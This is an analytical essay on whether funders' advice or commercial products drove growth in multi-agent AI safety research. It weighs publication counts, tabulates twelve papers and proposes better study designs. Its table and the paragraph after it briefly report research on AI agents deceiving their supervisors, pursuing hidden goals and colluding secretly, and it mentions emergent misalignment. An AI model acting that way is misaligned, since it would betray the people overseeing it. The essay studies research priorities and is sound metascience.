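The three safety areas grew by nearly the same factor: 2.3 for safety by design, 2.4 for multi-agent safety and 2.6 for sparse coding. Sparse coding had neither the funders' advice nor the commercial agents to prompt its growth. The simplest explanation is that the second edition was more thorough, since its compilers spent about two hours on each entry instead of one. The review therefore gives no evidence that multi-agent safety grew unusually fast within technical AI safety, but the counts are too small to rule it out. If outputs appeared independently, the 95% range for multi-agent safety's growth would be about 1.2-fold to 5-fold.

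Dividing one cell's growth by another's could show the effect of advice, but the available numbers aren't good enough. Among areas with products, multi-agent safety grew 2.4-fold while peer-reviewed work on code generation stayed level at an annual rate of 42 papers, which would suggest that advice more than doubled growth. But the review that counted those papers also counted grey literature, such as blog posts, technical reports and preprints, which grew 5.7-fold, from six items in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Using that count instead would suggest that advice held research back. A fair comparison would use one index, the same search rules and the same months for all four cells.

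Even good counts of papers would be hard to interpret, because some papers take much longer to produce than others. A group can record how three models interact in a few weeks, while a proof about a system's behaviour may take years. Delaney and colleagues' reviewers considered guaranteed safe AI particularly ambitious, so slow growth in that area could reflect its difficulty rather than weak advice.

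The areas also differed in funding. By the time of the 2024 analysis, ARIA had already committed £59 million to guaranteed safe AI, more than it later gave Scaling Trust. Safety by design had both advice and money, yet its list of outputs grew no faster than the others. This is evidence against the idea that funders can quickly create a field by calling for it, but weaker evidence about the long run, because such research takes time and some of its products are software.

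Code-generation research also had outside guidance. Business Finland, a public funder, paid for the review of code-generation agents as part of a project with eight Finnish companies that wanted the research. The cell therefore represents an area without advice from safety funders, not one without any guidance.

A surprising discovery can also matter more than both causes. Delaney and colleagues' list of neglected areas included "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, and describes the topic as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. A striking result that other laboratories could build on seems at least as likely a cause of that work as the advice, though an analyst could credit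 the advice because the topic is close to model organisms and no product prompted it.

The code-generation literature is more useful as evidence about which problems researchers choose. The Finnish-funded review sorts the reasons for using several agents into nine categories. Better performance is the most common, followed by handling complex tasks, and none of the nine is safety. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from improving algorithms to practical engineering, including reliability, managing workflows and calling tools. The commercial explanation predicts this focus on making a single principal's team perform better. But the Finnish-funded review included only studies that tested how well agents write code, so it would have excluded many papers on harm.

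### Twelve papers

The papers themselves may show signs of influence. Six of the twelve in the table are the papers plainly motivated by safety on two pages of the cs.MA listing, one from October 2025 and one from early March 2026. The other six came from keyword searches for work on principals, mixed motives and multi-agent security, so they include more multi-principal work than a random sample would. The table gives examples and is not a reliable measure of proportions.

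| Paper | Main concern | Whose agents |
|---|---|---|
| *LegalSim* | Exploiting court procedure | Opposing parties' |
| Hu and colleagues | Aligning agents one by one is not enough | Either kind |
| *Audit the Whisper* | Hidden collusion | Either kind |
| *The Social Cost of Intelligence* | Spread of stereotypes | Either kind |
| *A Vision for Access Control* | Who may see or do what | Either kind |
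| *Thought Virus* | Misalignment that spreads | Either kind |
| *MPAC* | Coordination without a common boss | Different principals' |
| *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* | Loyalty when dealing with others | One principal's, facing outsiders |
| *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* | Conflicting users | One agent, several principals |
| Rauba and colleagues | Agents that deceive their supervisor | One principal's |
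| *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | Finding risks before deployment | Mostly one principal's |
| Schroeder de Witt | Attacks and collusion among agents | Both kinds |

Most of the papers in the first half concern a harm that could arise with one principal or several. In any larger study, a coder forced to choose between the two would often be guessing, so the study needs a third category for papers that don't specify who owns the agents.

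Among the six papers from the keyword searches, the most common reason given for the work is deployment. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* points to products already on sale, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* to real deployments, and Schroeder de Witt to deployments he expects soon. Rauba and colleagues start from evidence that LLM agents pursue hidden goals. Schroeder de Witt also calls the subject neglected and scattered across disciplines, which is close to the funders' argument. But researchers commonly cite neglect as a reason for a paper on any subject, and they can notice it without reading a funder's report.

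The table leaves out funding and citations. Recording them would require checking every acknowledgement and reference list, and even a complete record would miss much of the Foundation's influence. People use acknowledgements to thank their funders. If a student hears a talk on collusion at the Foundation's summer school, changes her thesis topic and lives on a national scholarship, her paper will acknowledge the scholarship but show no sign of the Foundation's large influence on her choice.

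Citations can also overstate a report's influence. Researchers often finish their experiments and then cite a well-known report in the first paragraph to show that the subject matters. Removing such a citation would not change the question, the method or the results. A paper that tests a hypothesis based on a failure described in the report is better evidence of influence. Someone coding citations should therefore record how the paper uses each one, as well as whether it appears.

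It is hard to tell, for example, whether the Foundation's advice influenced Schroeder de Witt's agenda. The agenda cites the Foundation's risk report as an early overview of the field, but dates the field to 2023, before the report existed. He and Lewis Hammond, the report's lead author, had written a paper together on secret collusion in 2024. The citation could therefore reflect influence, agreement or an existing collaboration. The Foundation's earlier grant to his Oxford group may also have shaped the agenda in ways the citation doesn't show.

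The funders' references show how closely advice and research overlap. *The Science of Agent Networks* cites seven works. Hammond is an author of three, and his colleague Tilli wrote a fourth. One of Hammond's papers is on the formal definition of collective agency that the funders request in their call. In that case advice and research on a subject with little commercial value did coincide, but Hammond was involved in both. Two of the other cited works, on attacks that spread between LLMs and on combining safe models to do harm, were already in the 2024 edition of the annual review, so the funders adopted problems that researchers had found before the call.

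Arb Research, which compiles the review, names the Foundation, Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as funders of work on tools for aligning several AI systems. It lists them for the programme as a whole, not for each of its 12 outputs. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review.

Some influence takes longer to appear. According to the 2024 review, Vincent Conitzer's group, one of the Foundation's first grantees, hoped that its emphasis on cooperation and benefit to people would have "framing & founder effects on the new academic field" of game theory for AI. If that worked, later researchers would take the emphasis for granted and cite the most recent work on their particular game, so citations might not show the group's influence.

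Large companies also influence which problems researchers study. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any major American university they tracked, and that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' priorities. A researcher who takes a problem from a Google DeepMind paper has followed a kind of advice, though not from a funder. If we counted only charities' reports as advice, we would attribute this influence to products or fashion instead.

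### A study that would do better

A better study would begin with a random sample of papers from before and after 2024, drawn from machine learning, security and general AI as well as multiagent systems. Two people would read each paper without seeing its date, authors or acknowledgements. They would record whose agents it concerns, whether it measures a harm, and whether removing the safety framing would change the experiments. The study would report how often the two readers agreed. They could still guess the age of many papers from the vocabulary, but hiding the dates would make them less likely to find a trend just because they expected one.

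If the multi-principal share rose from 20% to 35%, a study would need about 138 safety papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. cs.MA probably has 250 from 2025 alone. In 2022 and 2023 it had about 90 entries a month, and if 7% were about safety, that is about 75 a year. The earlier sample would therefore have to include nearly every relevant paper from both years, or draw heavily on other categories.

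Publication histories would show who changed subject. Some people who published multi-principal papers in 2025 had studied the same problems since 2019, some had switched from other subjects, and some were publishing for the first time. Advice is unlikely to explain the first group's choices. For those who switched, researchers could compare the date of the first paper on the new subject with the dates of talks, summer schools and grants. A switch soon after a summer school would suggest that the school influenced the choice, but people also apply to summer schools because they have already decided to switch.

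Funders could help with that problem by sharing the scores they gave to applications. The comparison of winners with near-miss applicants, which the Foundation could make for its doctoral fellowships, would then work for grants too. Let x be an applicant's score, c the cut-off, and F equal 1 for those who won a grant and 0 for the others. A simple model of the number of multi-principal papers each applicant publishes over the next three years is:

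papers = a + τF + b(x − c)

Here a is the expected number for an unfunded applicant at the cut-off, b accounts for stronger applicants publishing more, and τ is the effect of winning. The joint call will support at most a few dozen projects, so the estimate would be imprecise unless several funders pooled their records. Most papers from the 2026 winners will appear in 2028 or later, which leaves time to agree on the method before anyone can see the results.

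This comparison measures the effect of money, not of advice. The rejected applicants read the same call, spent weeks on a proposal about multi-principal agents, and may have gone on to do the work anyway. If they did, τ would be close to zero even if the call had changed what both groups studied. To measure the effect of advice, a funder could choose at random which of several hundred suitable researchers receive a personal briefing or an invitation to a workshop, and compare what the two groups publish. It would be better to randomise whole departments, because researchers who received the advice would talk to colleagues who hadn't, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

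Interviews could fill in what the papers leave out. The interviewer should ask about the choice of topic before mentioning any funder, and ask what the researcher would have worked on otherwise. Old proposals, emails and supervisors' notes are better evidence than memory, because people tend to remember their choices as more deliberate than they were. Someone independent of the funders should conduct the interviews, because a researcher who hopes for another grant is unlikely to tell the Foundation that its report made no difference.
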